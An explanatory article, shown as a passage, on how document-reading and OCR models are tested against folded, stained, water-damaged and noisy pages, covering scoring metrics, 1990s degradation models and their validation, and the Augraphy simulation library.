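# Testing document-reading models on damaged, degraded and adversarial pages

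## How document models read a page, and how a test on damaged pages works

Document parsing converts a page image into text and structure that a computer can search, copy or calculate with. Its oldest part is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters. Parsed pages are used in accounting systems and archives, and as training text for large language models. A document model is any system that takes a page image and returns text, structure or answers.

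Most published scores for document models come from clean pages that were rendered by software or scanned with care. Paper in use picks up folds, stains and water marks, and a cheap scanner or a phone held at an angle adds more faults. A test on damaged pages measures how much accuracy a model keeps on such pages. The tester takes pages whose correct reading is known, damages the images, runs the model and scores its output against that reading. The damage has to be a corruption, meaning a change to the image that leaves the page's intended content, and so the correct reading, unchanged. Corruption is called simulated damage when software applies it to a digital image, and physical damage when it arises on paper or in a real scanner, camera or screen.

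### Three kinds of document model

In a multi-stage pipeline, a layout detector first draws boxes around the regions of the page, such as paragraphs, tables and formulas. Separate recognisers then read each region, and a last step puts the pieces in reading order and writes one file, usually in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. The parts can be small and run in parallel, so pipelines are fast. The tradeoff, according to *SEA-Vision* (2026), is that errors accumulate from stage to stage. If the detector misses a paragraph because a crease runs through it, the recogniser never receives that paragraph, even if the words are legible.

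An end-to-end OCR model is a single network that converts a whole page image to markup in one pass. It has no separate detector that can fail, but it generates text the way a language model does, so it can produce text that is not on the page. *MDPBench* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that long pages cause such hallucinations. Pipelines held the top places on the main leaderboard until July 2026, when *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) presented an end-to-end model that passed them with a score of 96.58 out of 100, using a network of only 0.8 billion parameters.

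The third kind is the general vision-language model (VLM), such as those in the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen families, which takes images and text together and produces text. It need not be built specifically for documents. The user supplies the page and asks for a transcript, or for the total on an invoice. *OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test set behind that leaderboard, found that the general VLMs of the time handled handwritten notes and fuzzy scans better than pipelines did. They did much worse on newspapers, where the small, dense type ran into limits on image resolution and output length.

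These kinds of system have since become harder to tell apart, and "pipeline" now describes the order of the work more than the type of software. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduced the PureDocBench test set, counts MinerU2.5 and Dolphin-v2 as multi-stage systems although each uses one VLM for both layout and recognition.

Testers give these models several tasks. Transcription covers all the text, and full parsing adds formulas and reading order. Layout detection locates and labels each region. Table recognition recovers the rows and columns as well as the words in the cells. Page classification identifies only the type of document, such as a letter or an invoice, and question answering retrieves one fact from the page. Damage affects some tasks more than others, so a model's robustness on one task is a poor guide to its robustness on another. A model can often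 classify an invoice from its shape when hardly a word is legible, but answering a question about the total may depend on reading a single digit.

### What happens to a page between the printer and the file

Damage can begin in the printer. Low toner leaves strokes thin or broken, thermal receipts fade, and on thin paper the text on the back shows through. Handling causes more damage. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, a set of pages printed or displayed and then captured again, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) folded sheets down the middle, rolled them, crumpled them, bent their corners and curved them like the pages of a bound book. Staples, spilt drinks, damp and age also damage pages.

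Capturing a page as an image adds further damage. A scanner can leave bands across the image, and in a thick book the gutter falls into shadow and the lines of text near it bend. A photocopier adds mottling, and each copy of a copy loses more detail. A hand-held phone can introduce perspective distortion, glare, shadow, poor focus and, in dim light, sensor noise. When someone photographs a screen, its pixel grid interferes with the camera's and produces ripples known as moiré. Messaging services and social media also shrink and compress images, which smears small type. A recaptured page is one that started out digital, was printed or displayed on a screen, and was then scanned or photographed.

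A simulator that applies its effects in the wrong order will produce pages that don't occur in real offices. For example, a crease in a sheet bends the text and casts a shadow that changes with the light. Photocopying the sheet turns the crease into a printed line on a new, flat page, where the text still looks bent.

Four common kinds of damage differ in what they do to the strokes of the letters, to the background and to the geometry of the page:

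| Damage | Strokes | Background | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Worn or broken along the crease, intact elsewhere | A thin light or dark line, often with shading on one side | Lines of text bend at the crease |
| Stain | Usually complete, but with less contrast; hidden if the stain is dark | A patch of colour with a visible edge | No change |
| Water damage | Ink may run, so strokes spread, blur or wash out | Tide marks and uneven tone | Paper buckles as it dries, and lines wave |
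| Noise | Ragged edges and small gaps | Specks, some as big as a full stop | No change |

Each column affects a different part of the reading. Broken strokes make one letter look like another. A model can mistake a background speck between two digits for a decimal point, or the edge of a stain for a ruled line in a table. Bent geometry first interferes with reading the layout. *DocLayNet* (Pfitzmann, Auer and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 80,863 pages with hand-drawn layout boxes, left out scans wherever possible because upright rectangles do not fit a rotated or skewed page. Water causes all three kinds of damage at once, but it is easy to leave out of a test. None of the five physical conditions that Cui and colleagues set up involves water, and it is not among the leading effects in any of PureDocBench's ten simulated scenes.

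### Ground truth, matched versions and severity levels

Ground truth is the correct text, structure or answer against which the tester scores the output. Producing it takes a lot of work. For the 981 pages of the first OmniDocBench, Ouyang and colleagues used existing models to write a draft, had annotators verify every character, and then had three researchers repair the formulas and tables that would not render. PureDocBench instead uses language models to generate each page as web code, which a browser renders as an image. The ground truth comes from that same code, and people check the result.

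Damaged copies of a clean page can use the same ground truth as the original. Clean and damaged images of the same page, scored against that ground truth, are matched versions. A test needs them because they keep the content fixed and vary only the condition of the image. Ouyang and colleagues instead compared the error on pages they had labelled as fuzzy scans with the error on pages free of special problems. InternVL2-76B, a general VLM, had an average text error of 0.120 on the fuzzy scans and 0.261 on the trouble-free pages. Blur doesn't make a page easier to read, but the two groups held different documents, and the fuzzy ones were presumably easier in some other way.

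A damaged page can't always inherit all of the clean page's ground truth. Crumpling a page doesn't change its words, but it moves the coordinates of every box. A tester who bends pages can therefore keep the ground truth for text and tables, but must warp or redraw it for layout. Damage that wipes out a word is no longer a corruption in the strict sense, because the image no longer contains the answer.

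A severity level is a preset strength at which the tester applies a corruption, for instance one of five steps from barely visible blur to heavy blur. Testing at several levels shows whether a model's performance falls steadily or holds up and then drops sharply. Levels are easy to set in software, where strength is a number in the code. The strength of a real coffee stain can't be set this way, and physical test sets mostly offer named conditions ("folded", "low light") instead of levels.

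### How the scores work

For text the standard measure is normalised edit distance. Count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output $s$ into the ground truth $t$, and divide by the length of the longer string:

$$d(s,t)=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, but papers don't apply this definition consistently. Cui and colleagues print the formula as one minus this ratio, which is a similarity, then treat the result as a distance a few lines later. *Infinity Parser* (2025) divides by the length of the target string, so a model whose output is longer than the target can score above 1. Anyone comparing figures across papers should check which version each paper uses.

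Edit distance doesn't account for how much each character matters. PureDocBench includes a bill of lading, a receipt for shipped goods, with a total of USD 426,370.00. GLM-OCR, a pipeline, read it as 420,370.00. One of the ten characters is wrong, so the distance is 0.1, but the amount is off by 6,000 dollars. If the model had instead dropped the comma and written 426370.00, the distance would also have been 0.1, but the amount would have been right. Over a page of 2,000 characters, either error gives a distance of only 0.0005, which is too small to show on a leaderboard. GLM-OCR made this mistake on the clean version of the page, though it copied the same amount correctly where the document spelled it out in words. A wrong figure on a stained page therefore doesn't prove that the stain caused the error, and the matched clean version is the first thing to check.

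One answer to this problem is to test facts directly. *Infinity Parser* describes olmOCR-Bench as checking simple statements about each page that a program can mark true or false, much as programmers test pieces of code. This method catches a wrong total only if someone has written a check for that total.

Before it can compute edit distance, the scoring program must match each piece of output to the corresponding piece of ground truth. OmniDocBench's program extracts tables, formulas and code, splits the remaining text into paragraphs, and pairs these with the reference paragraphs, merging neighbours where that gives a better fit. It leaves headers, footers, page numbers and captions out of the score because models handle them in too many different ways, so a stain over the page number does not lower the score. To score reading order, the program also computes edit distance on the sequence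 of text blocks.

Tables need a measure that notices structure. Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, proposed tree-edit-distance-based similarity, or TEDS. It treats a table as a tree: the table branches into header and body, these into rows, and the rows into cells. Adding or removing a node costs 1. Replacing a cell with one that spans a different number of rows or columns also costs 1, and where only the text differs the cost is the normalised edit distance between the two texts. Then

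$$\mathrm{TEDS}(T_a,T_b)=1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(T_a,T_b)}{\max(|T_a|,|T_b|)}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of nodes. A perfect table scores 1, or 100 on the scale that most papers use. Zhong and colleagues tried it on tables they had spoiled on purpose. In one they pushed 90% of the first row's cells down out of line, and TEDS fell to 34.9, while an older measure that compares neighbouring cells still gave 80.3. In another they altered characters at random with a chance of one in ten; TEDS gave 93.2 and the older measure 19.1. TEDS is plainly the better of the two. Even so, 93 is a flattering mark for a table of measurements with that many wrong digits. Put the misread 420,370.00 into a table of five rows and four columns, which makes 28 nodes, and TEDS comes to 99.6.

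Formulas raise the opposite difficulty, since LaTeX, the notation in which models write mathematics, allows many spellings of one formula. *Image Over Text* (2024) gives the example (x+y)+z=x+(y+z). A model wrote it with ordinary brackets where the ground truth used the commands for stretching brackets. The two print identically, yet the edit distance was 0.571, and a version that misread the z as a 2 but matched the bracket style scored better. The paper's remedy is character detection matching (CDM). The program renders both formulas as images with every symbol in its own colour, so that it can locate each one. It pairs the symbols by identity, position and order, throws out pairs that differ or whose positions do not fit together, and computes

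$$\mathrm{CDM}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the matched symbols, $FP$ the surplus ones in the output and $FN$ the ones the model missed.

PureDocBench and Real5-OmniDocBench both calculate an overall score by averaging CDM, TEDS and 100 × (1 − text edit distance). This score does not include reading order.

Layout detection has its own measure, mean average precision (mAP), which comes from object detection. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a true box enough, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true boxes found. As the detector accepts less and less confident boxes, recall rises and precision tends to fall; the area under that curve is the average precision, $AP$. *HybriDLA* (2025) writes out the usual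 form, which averages over all classes of region $C$ and over ten overlap thresholds $T$ from 0.50 to 0.95:

$$\mathrm{mAP}=\frac{1}{|C|\,|T|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{t\in T}AP_{c,t}$$

A score of 100 mAP is out of reach in practice because people disagree about layout. Pfitzmann and colleagues scored trained annotators against one another and found agreement of 82 to 83 mAP. The best detector in the study reached 76.8, and on tables it came closer to the reference boxes than the annotators came to each other. A drop of two or three points on damaged pages is small compared with the annotators' disagreement. For page classification and question answering, the basic score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

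### ImageNet-C, the template

The general plan of a corruption test comes from research on photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which uses software to damage the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. The 15 types of damage fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 damaged versions of the validation set. Under the rules, researchers should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

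Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, for which they chose AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error and its mean are

$$CE^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad mCE^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE^{f}_{c}$$

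usually given as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much stronger classifier, scored 76.7.

Any baseline can put the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice can change which model ranks higher, so the paper's remark that any baseline will do is only partly true. Suppose model A errs on 20% of noisy images and 60% of foggy ones, and model B on 40% and 35%. Each model's error rates are divided by the baseline's and then averaged, so a lower score is better. With a baseline that errs on 40% and 80%, A scores 0.63 and B 0.72, so A is ahead. With a baseline that errs on 80% and 60%, A still scores 0.63, but B drops to 0.54 and moves ahead. The baseline's error rates determine how much each corruption counts, which matters for anyone who applies the formula to documents and has to pick a new baseline.

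A model can also have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. To measure the effect of damage separately, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error before dividing, and call the result the relative mCE. ResNet-50 had a relative mCE of 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, although its clean error was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Newer classifiers were more accurate, but damage raised their error by about as much. A simpler measure of the loss is retention, which is accuracy on damaged images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A model with higher retention can still be less accurate on damaged pages. For example, a model that falls from 40% to 36% retains 90% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 80% to 60% retains only 75%.

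Some corruptions used to test image classifiers, such as snow and frost, do not apply to invoices. Scoring also differs because a transcript, unlike an object label, can be partly right. Document researchers could still borrow the use of fixed corruptions, graded severity and a common reference. They also faced the same open question of whether simulated damage predicts failure on real images.

Corruption tests measure a model's average-case robustness. The tester picks common kinds of damage without regard to the model and counts how often the model is still right. An adversarial perturbation tests the worst case, because it is a small change to an image computed to make a particular model fail.

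## Kanungo's degradation model and the 1990s dispute over validation

OCR researchers were debating simulated damage decades before ImageNet-C. In *Document Systems Analysis*, a history of OCR test data drawn largely from committee minutes, Nagy (2010) reports that in 1971 an IEEE subcommittee wanted a set of systematically degraded letters and digits and planned to ask the OCR pioneer Jacob Rabinow to obtain it. In 1974, the subcommittee's parent committee discussed at length whether artificial data was acceptable.

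In the 1990s, researchers developed explicit models of how printing and scanning degrade a character, and proposed two competing ways to check such a model against real scans. The OCR engines of the time read black-and-white images and are long obsolete, so their error counts are only of historical interest. But the argument about what makes a simulation valid applies equally to current document models.

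### Baird's defect model

To test an OCR engine in the early 1990s, researchers scanned pages, typed out the text by hand, cross-checked the typing and compared it with the engine's output. Kanungo, Haralick and colleagues call this method expensive, laborious and prone to error in *A Statistical, Nonparametric Methodology for Document Degradation Model Validation* (2000). A simulator instead adds damage to a page produced by a typesetting program, so the researcher already knows the identity, font and position of every character. The researcher can set the same text in one column or two and in any typeface, increase the damage until the engine fails, and make as many samples as the experiment needs. Simulated characters can also train a classifier or help tune a noise filter. All of these uses depend on the simulated damage resembling real damage.

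Henry Baird of AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote the first such model. His 1990 patent application, *Generation and use of defective images in image analysis*, sets out ten kinds of defect. The program starts from the outline of a character, which it rotates, stretches and shifts by small random amounts before drawing it as pixels. It then imitates a scanner. Blur spreads each point of ink over its neighbours in a bell-shaped pattern, typically with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels. Speckle varies the sensitivity of each light sensor, and jitter moves the sensors slightly off their grid. Finally, the program turns every pixel darker than a threshold black and the rest white. Baird set the threshold at 0.25, on a scale where full black is 1, because a stroke one pixel wide then survives the typical blur unbroken.

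Each parameter has an average and a spread, and Baird took some of these from measurements. For example, the widths of characters on poor images such as faxes varied with a standard deviation of about 5%. He also summarized the parameters in a single number, the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each parameter's departure from its average by its spread and combines the results. A user could ask for characters within a chosen range of distances, which amounts to setting a severity level, 29 years before ImageNet-C. But the distance measures how unusual a character's defects are, and an unusual character isn't always hard to read.

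Baird used the generator mainly to train classifiers, including one for printed Tibetan. Kanungo, Baird and three colleagues wrote that it had two faults as a way of testing OCR. It damaged characters one at a time, so neighbouring letters could never run together, and a set of isolated characters doesn't contain letters in the same proportions as real text. They added that nobody had validated the model statistically.

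### Kanungo's model step by step

Tapas Kanungo's model damages a whole page at once. It takes a black-and-white image in which every pixel is either ink or background, and first measures the distance $d$ from each pixel to the nearest edge of a character. It then decides at random, pixel by pixel, whether to flip ink to background or background to ink. In the version that Kanungo, Haralick and colleagues (1994) published in *Document Degradation Models*, the probabilities are

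$$P(\text{background}\to\text{ink}\mid d)=a_0e^{-a d^2}+\eta_b$$

$$P(\text{ink}\to\text{background}\mid d)=b_0e^{-b d^2}+\eta_f$$

Here $a_0$ and $b_0$ set how likely a pixel near an edge is to flip, and $a$ and $b$ set how fast that likelihood falls with distance from the edge. The two $\eta$ terms add a constant chance of flipping anywhere, which puts specks in the margins and pinholes in thick strokes. With the disk size $k$, described below, the model has seven parameters. The 2000 version uses a single $\eta$, so it has six.

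With $a_0=1$, $a=2$ and $\eta=0$, a pixel nearest the edge ($d=1$) has an $e^{-2}$ chance of flipping, or about 0.135, while a pixel one step further away ($d=2$) has an $e^{-8}$ chance, or about 0.0003. The outlines of letters therefore become ragged, but blank paper stays blank. If $a$ falls to 0.9, the chances rise to 0.41 and 0.027, and the damage reaches further from the edge. A letter-size page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.4 million pixels, so even $\eta=0.001$ flips about 8,400 of them, whatever their distance from an edge.

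The last step is a morphological closing. The program thickens all the ink with a small disk of diameter $k$, then thins it by the same amount. Large shapes return roughly to their old outlines, but gaps too narrow for the disk stay filled, so pinholes disappear and letters that almost touched may join. The model includes this step because a scanner's optics blur neighbouring pixels together, whereas the random flips treat each pixel independently. The closing also fills some of the holes the flips made, so the formulas don't give the share of altered pixels in the finished image. Kanungo and colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that this share is difficult to work out.

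The model reproduces the appearance of degraded characters without simulating the physics of toner and light. This helped make it popular, since anyone with a clean black-and-white page could run it. Kieu, Visani and colleagues (2012), in *A character degradation model for grayscale ancient document images*, describe it as widely used in robustness tests, but point out that it works only on black-and-white images, while most document images are greyscale. It cannot represent a pale tea stain, for example, because thresholding either turns the stain solid black or removes it. Simulating folds, stains and water damage required later software such as Augraphy.

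### Validation by OCR errors

One group of researchers judged a simulation by the mistakes an OCR engine makes on it. In *Validation of simulated OCR data sets* (1994), George Nagy proposed running the same classifier on scanned and simulated characters and comparing the two confusion matrices, which count how often the classifier returned each answer for each true character. If the classifier reads "e" as "c" on 3% of real scans, it should do so on about 3% of simulated ones. Nagy argued that this is more practical than comparing the images themselves.

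In *Validation of document image defect models for optical character recognition* (1994), Li, Lopresti and Tomkins defined a defect model as valid if the OCR errors it causes are "effectively indistinguishable" from the errors on real scanned documents. They proposed two ways to measure this.

The Vector Space method adapts a technique from information retrieval. A search engine can represent each document as a list of word counts and compare two documents by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The Vector Space method counts kinds of OCR error instead of words. Suppose an OCR engine reads "e" as "c" 30 times on real pages and "l" as "1" 10 times. If it makes those errors 10 and 30 times on the simulated pages, the cosine is 0.6, a poor match. If it makes them 60 and 20 times, the cosine is a perfect 1, even though the simulated pages produced twice as many errors, so a tester has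 to check the total error rate as well.

The Coin Bias method simulates an observer who looks at OCR errors and guesses whether they came from real or simulated pages. If the observer does no better than a coin toss, the simulation passes.

A larger study, *Validation of image defect models for optical character recognition* (Li, Lopresti and colleagues, 1996), compared four such measures on more than ten million scanned and synthesised characters in three fonts. The measures could distinguish between fonts whatever the text, and between different scans of the same font. That sensitivity is useful, but it complicates the definition, because no simulator can match two sets of real scans that cause distinguishable errors. "Indistinguishable from real pages" has to mean pages from a particular printer and scanner with particular settings, so a simulator that passes for one office's pages may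 fail for another's.

### Validation by the images

Kanungo, Haralick and their colleagues wanted a test that involved no OCR engine. They asked whether real and simulated characters could have come from the same statistical population. An ordinary test would estimate how common each possible image is, but that is hopeless here. A letter drawn on a grid of 30 by 30 pixels can take $2^{900}$ forms, and a researcher might have a thousand examples. They therefore used a permutation test, which needs only a measure of distance between letters:

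1. Collect a set $X$ of $N$ real letters and a set $Y$ of $M$ simulated ones, all of the same character, such as "e".
2. To compare two letters, line up their centres and count the pixels that differ. This is the Hamming distance, $\delta(x,y)$.
3. Find the distance from each letter to its nearest neighbour in the other set, and average these distances over both sets. Call the result $D_0$.
4. Mix all the letters together, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and calculate the average again. Do this 1,000 times.
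5. The p-value is the share of random deals whose distance is at least as large as $D_0$. If it is below 0.05, reject the idea that the two sets came from the same population.

In symbols, the distance between the sets is

$$D(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y}\delta(x,y)+\sum_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}\delta(x,y)}{N+M}$$

If real and simulated letters are alike, it doesn't matter which pile a letter is in, and $D_0$ should look like any of the shuffled distances. If they differ, shuffling mixes the two kinds and brings nearest neighbours closer together, so $D_0$ is unusually large compared with the shuffled distances.

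A test like this also needs a power function, which shows how often it detects differences of various sizes. Kanungo and colleagues fixed one simulated set at $a=b=1.5$, varied the setting for the other, and plotted how often the test rejected. The curve has a notch where the settings agree. The rejection rate there is near 5%, the false-rejection rate built into the test, and it climbs towards 100% on either side. With 60 letters in each set, the test failed to reject $a=b=1.7$ about 90% of the time but easily rejected 2.0 and 0.9. This means it usually missed a change in the flip probability at $d=1$ from 22% to 18%, but readily detected a change to 14%. Larger samples narrow the notch, so the test can detect smaller differences.

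The researchers also used the power function to choose the distance measure. They mixed five letters "c" into a set of "e"s to imitate the misidentified letters that can occur in real data. This made the plain average perform worse but had little effect on an average that discards the highest and lowest tenth of the distances. The trimmed average was also better than the median at detecting real differences.

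To test the model on real scans, Kanungo and colleagues printed a LaTeX page and made five photocopies, one at the normal setting, two darker and two lighter. They scanned the copies at 300 dots per inch, fitted the model's parameters to the scans and compared real and simulated "e"s. The test rejected the model less than 5% of the time with 10 letters in each set, 46% of the time with 20, and every time with 60.

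They also compared real letters with other real letters, and the test rejected about 5% of the time, as expected. However, they had shuffled the letters before splitting them into two groups, to hide systematic differences between pages, such as slight variations in skew. Without the shuffling, two groups of real letters might have failed the test too.

### Why passing the test does not prove equivalence

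The simulator and its parameters were the same at 10 letters as at 60, so it passed with 10 only because the sample was too small to expose the difference. Kanungo and colleagues state explicitly that a pass means the evidence is too weak to reject the model.

The failure at 60 is not very informative either. Every simulator is an approximation, so a large enough sample will always reveal some difference from reality. Kanungo and colleagues call it "futile" to test whether the two populations are equal, and say the same of comparisons between confusion matrices. They recommend using the test to choose between two simulators instead. The researcher compares each simulator with the same real sample, at the same sample size, and prefers the one with the higher p-value.

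This is more useful than a pass or a fail, but p-values are a crude way to rank simulators. The difference between two p-values can be due to chance when there are few letters, and both values drop to zero when there are many. A higher p-value also doesn't show that a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose, because it doesn't measure how far the simulator would shift a model's accuracy, which a tester needs to know.

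The test can also reject a match over differences that nobody would notice. Barney Smith and Qiu (2004), in *Statistical Image Differences, Degradation Features, and Character Distance Metrics*, applied it to a simplified relative of Baird's model with two parameters, blur width and threshold. They made two sets of the letter "W" with the same blur width but thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55. The letters look identical, yet the test rejected a common origin with probability 1.

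Some larger changes in the parameters mattered less. Blur turns the sharp edge of a stroke into a slope from black to white, and the threshold determines where on that slope the new edge falls. Different pairs of blur and threshold can therefore move the edge by the same distance and leave strokes equally thick. In an earlier account of the work, *Relating Statistical Image Differences and Degradation Features* (2002), Barney Smith and Qiu concluded that an error in the fitted parameters does less harm if it leaves the edge in the same place, and that it also does less harm to characters with few corners. When calibrating a simulator, it therefore makes sense to check stroke thickness before fine-tuning each parameter.

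### The objection to using an OCR engine

Kanungo and colleagues objected that using OCR errors to validate a simulator validates the simulator and the engine together. If the engine removes isolated specks before it reads the page, a simulator could add far too many specks and still pass, because the errors would not change. The engine's many internal settings could also change the result. Their own test depends on the choice of distance measure, but they argued that a count of differing pixels is much simpler than an OCR engine and easier to examine.

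The reply is that testers care about OCR errors. Nagy called his method more practical, and Li and his co-authors called their definition "more pragmatic". If the purpose is to predict how an engine will perform on real pages, a difference that never affects its output is harmless. Pixel counts can also miss differences that do affect the output. A few white pixels in the crossbar of an "e" can turn it into a "c", while the same number scattered around the outline may have no effect, yet the Hamming distance is the same in both cases.

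For testing document models, the error-based definition is better, provided that each validation result is applied only to the engine that produced it. A tester who validates an overly speckled simulator on the engine with the speck filter, then uses it to compare that engine with one that has no filter, will mark the second engine down for specks that real pages do not contain. A benchmark that ranks twenty models needs simulated and real errors to agree for all twenty, or at least for a varied sample of them.

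### The Los Alamos archive study

Hartley and Crumpton of New Mexico State University tried such a comparison on old documents from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because correcting OCR output by hand is expensive, their paper, *Quality of OCR for Degraded Text Images* (1999), explores whether an archive could predict the number of failures from the state of the page.

They took ten archive pages, ran them through the commercial engine Adobe Capture and corrected the output by hand. They saved the corrected text as a clean image, damaged that image in software and ran Capture on it again. This gave each old page a simulated counterpart with the same words, much as PureDocBench now pairs digitally damaged pages with recaptured ones.

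The program added simple noise in two steps. It first made the edges of the characters grow irregularly by about a pixel, as a photocopier does, and then dropped 150 white blobs at random over the page. Many landed on blank paper, but typically 20 to 40 broke characters. Hartley and Crumpton left out random black specks because the archive pages had few of them.

Capture flags whole words that it suspects of being wrong, and the number it flagged on the noisy copies was fairly close to the number on the originals. Hartley and Crumpton concluded that a simple noise model can predict the number of OCR errors well, but their evidence is weaker than that. Capture flagged many words that it had read correctly and missed a few that it had misread, so a count of suspect words is not a count of errors. The researchers had also run many informal tests to find noise settings that gave reasonable results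 across the chosen documents. Agreement on those same ten pages shows that they could fit the noise to the archive, which is easier than predicting errors on new pages. By the standard of Li and his co-authors, it would also matter whether the engine made the same kinds of error on the copies as on the originals, which a count of suspect words cannot show.

A second analysis, which came closer to a real prediction, did worse. On the original pages, Hartley and Crumpton counted the small fragments of ink left by broken characters (up to 10 pixels) and the large clumps formed by touching characters (more than 300 pixels). They then fitted a formula relating these counts to the number of suspect words. When they applied it to the noisy copies, they found a clear trend but a poor correlation. Other researchers had obtained good results from similar features, and Hartley and Crumpton guessed that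 their noise model did not suit an engine like Capture, which recognises whole words. If they were right, this is the dependence on the engine that Kanungo and colleagues warned about.

Some archive pages also had a thin white line through much of a row of text, presumably from a crease in the paper or a worn stretch of typewriter ribbon. The noise model could not reproduce this fault. Its randomly placed blobs break scattered letters, whereas a crease can damage most of the words in a sentence. Two pages could therefore have the same number of suspect words even though one was still easy to follow and the other had lost a whole line.

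## Augraphy and the simulation of folds, stains and water damage

Software that simulates folds and stains has to work in greyscale or colour, and it benefits from treating the print and the paper as separate layers. *Augraphy* (Groleau, Chee and colleagues, 2022) describes a free Python library that does this. Its 26 effects imitate what printing, handling, copying and scanning do to office documents.

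### Ink, paper and later handling

Augraphy damages a page in three phases. In the ink phase, it alters the text before adding any paper. It can add print showing through from the other side, streaks from a printer running out of ink, or ink that has spread. In the paper phase, a component called PaperFactory takes a picture of blank paper from a folder and crops and scales it to fit, and other effects add colour, texture or uneven light. The program then separates the text from its white background and blends it onto the sheet to simulate printing. In the post phase, it adds folds, staples, highlighter, or the effects of a dirty photocopier, a fax machine or JPEG compression to the printed page.

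This separation changes how a stain affects the text. For example, a page might have black ink (brightness 0) on white paper (brightness 255), and a brown stain with a brightness of 120 and an opacity of 36%. If the program lays the stain over the finished page, the paper darkens to 206 but the ink lightens to 43, so the contrast falls from 255 to 163. If it stains the paper before printing the text, the paper still darkens to 206 but the ink can stay at 0, leaving a contrast of 206. Coffee on a laser-printed page is closer to the second case, because coffee darkens paper but doesn't lighten black toner.

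The user lists the effects for each phase and gives each one a probability, so one run may fold the page and the next leave it flat. The OneOf wrapper picks a single effect from a group, such as a fax or photocopier effect. The pipeline returns the final image along with every intermediate image and the settings of each effect. A tester can therefore run a document model on the page after each step and find where the model starts to misread it.

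### What the developers tested

Groleau and colleagues used Augraphy to make damaged copies of 15 digital documents. They ran the OCR engine Tesseract on the clean pages and the damaged copies, and found that word accuracy on the copies was 52% lower on average and up to 84% lower. Although they had the true text, they used Tesseract's output from the clean pages as the ground truth. These figures therefore measure how much the output changed. If Tesseract misread a word on the clean page and made the same mistake on the damaged one, the word counted as correct.

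Tesseract probably made few mistakes on clean digital pages, so this bias may be small. A bigger limitation is that the damaged copies went through a pipeline of effects, so the result doesn't show which ones caused the errors. The paper describes the damaged pages as still readable by people, but the only manual check it reports was for a separate face-detection experiment, in which the researchers discarded images where the face was no longer reasonably visible.

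Groleau, Chee and colleagues (2023) used Augraphy to build *ShabbyPages*, a much larger collection for training and testing programs that clean up document images. They took 6,202 pages from 600 public documents and damaged each page with a random selection from 23 effects and 300 paper textures. The final run took less than half an hour on a 64-core machine.

To choose the settings, the team rendered a fresh sample of pages every day, met often to look at the output, and adjusted the effects until they were satisfied. The library's default settings also came from looking through several thousand images. This is a weaker standard than either method from the 1990s, because nobody measured whether the simulated pages matched real ones in their pixels or in the OCR errors they caused.

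The same team also made a companion set, ShabbyReal, that can be used for such a comparison. Five people printed pages and damaged them by hand with folds, wrinkles, smudges, crayon and splatters of ink or other liquids, and also scanned and faxed them. Making 200 pairs of clean and damaged pages took two weeks and cost about $2,000, or $10 a pair. Lining up the scans with the originals effectively doubled the cost. Old fax machines were hard to find, and many did not work.

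Groleau and colleagues trained a neural network to remove the damage from ShabbyPages, then applied it to ShabbyReal. They report that it removed much of the blur and shadow but made the letters bolder. On average, the cleaned pages had a structural similarity of 0.71 to the originals, where 1 means identical. They give no score for the pages before cleaning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They did not use ShabbyReal to check whether OCR engines fail in the same way on real and simulated damage. Success at cleaning would show that simulated damage is useful for training, but tests on simulated damage could still rank document models in the wrong order.

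### A recipe for stains, creases and spreading ink

The usual way to simulate a stain is to draw a shape, blur its edge and blend it with the page:

$$I'(x,y)=\bigl(1-\alpha\,m(x,y)\bigr)\,I(x,y)+\alpha\,m(x,y)\,C$$

Here $I$ is the original brightness of a pixel, $C$ is the colour of the stain and $\alpha$ is the stain's maximum opacity. The mask $m$ is 1 in the middle of the stain, 0 outside it and between 0 and 1 at the blurred edge. Where $m=1$, the difference between ink and paper shrinks to $1-\alpha$ of its original size, whatever the colour of the stain.

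The appendix to *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives actual settings for this and 14 other operations. They belong to a generator for sensitivity analysis, which can apply one kind of damage at a time. The digitally damaged pages on which PureDocBench scores models came from ten mixed scenes at a strength of 0.6. The generator's settings for five kinds of damage to ink and paper are:

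| Operation | How the program computes it | Strength 0.7 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stains | Soft, blurred ellipses | 4 stains, opacity up to 0.27 | 6 stains, opacity up to 0.36 |
| Wrinkles | Faint, blurred lines of shading | 4 lines, brightness ±18 | 6 lines, brightness ±23 |
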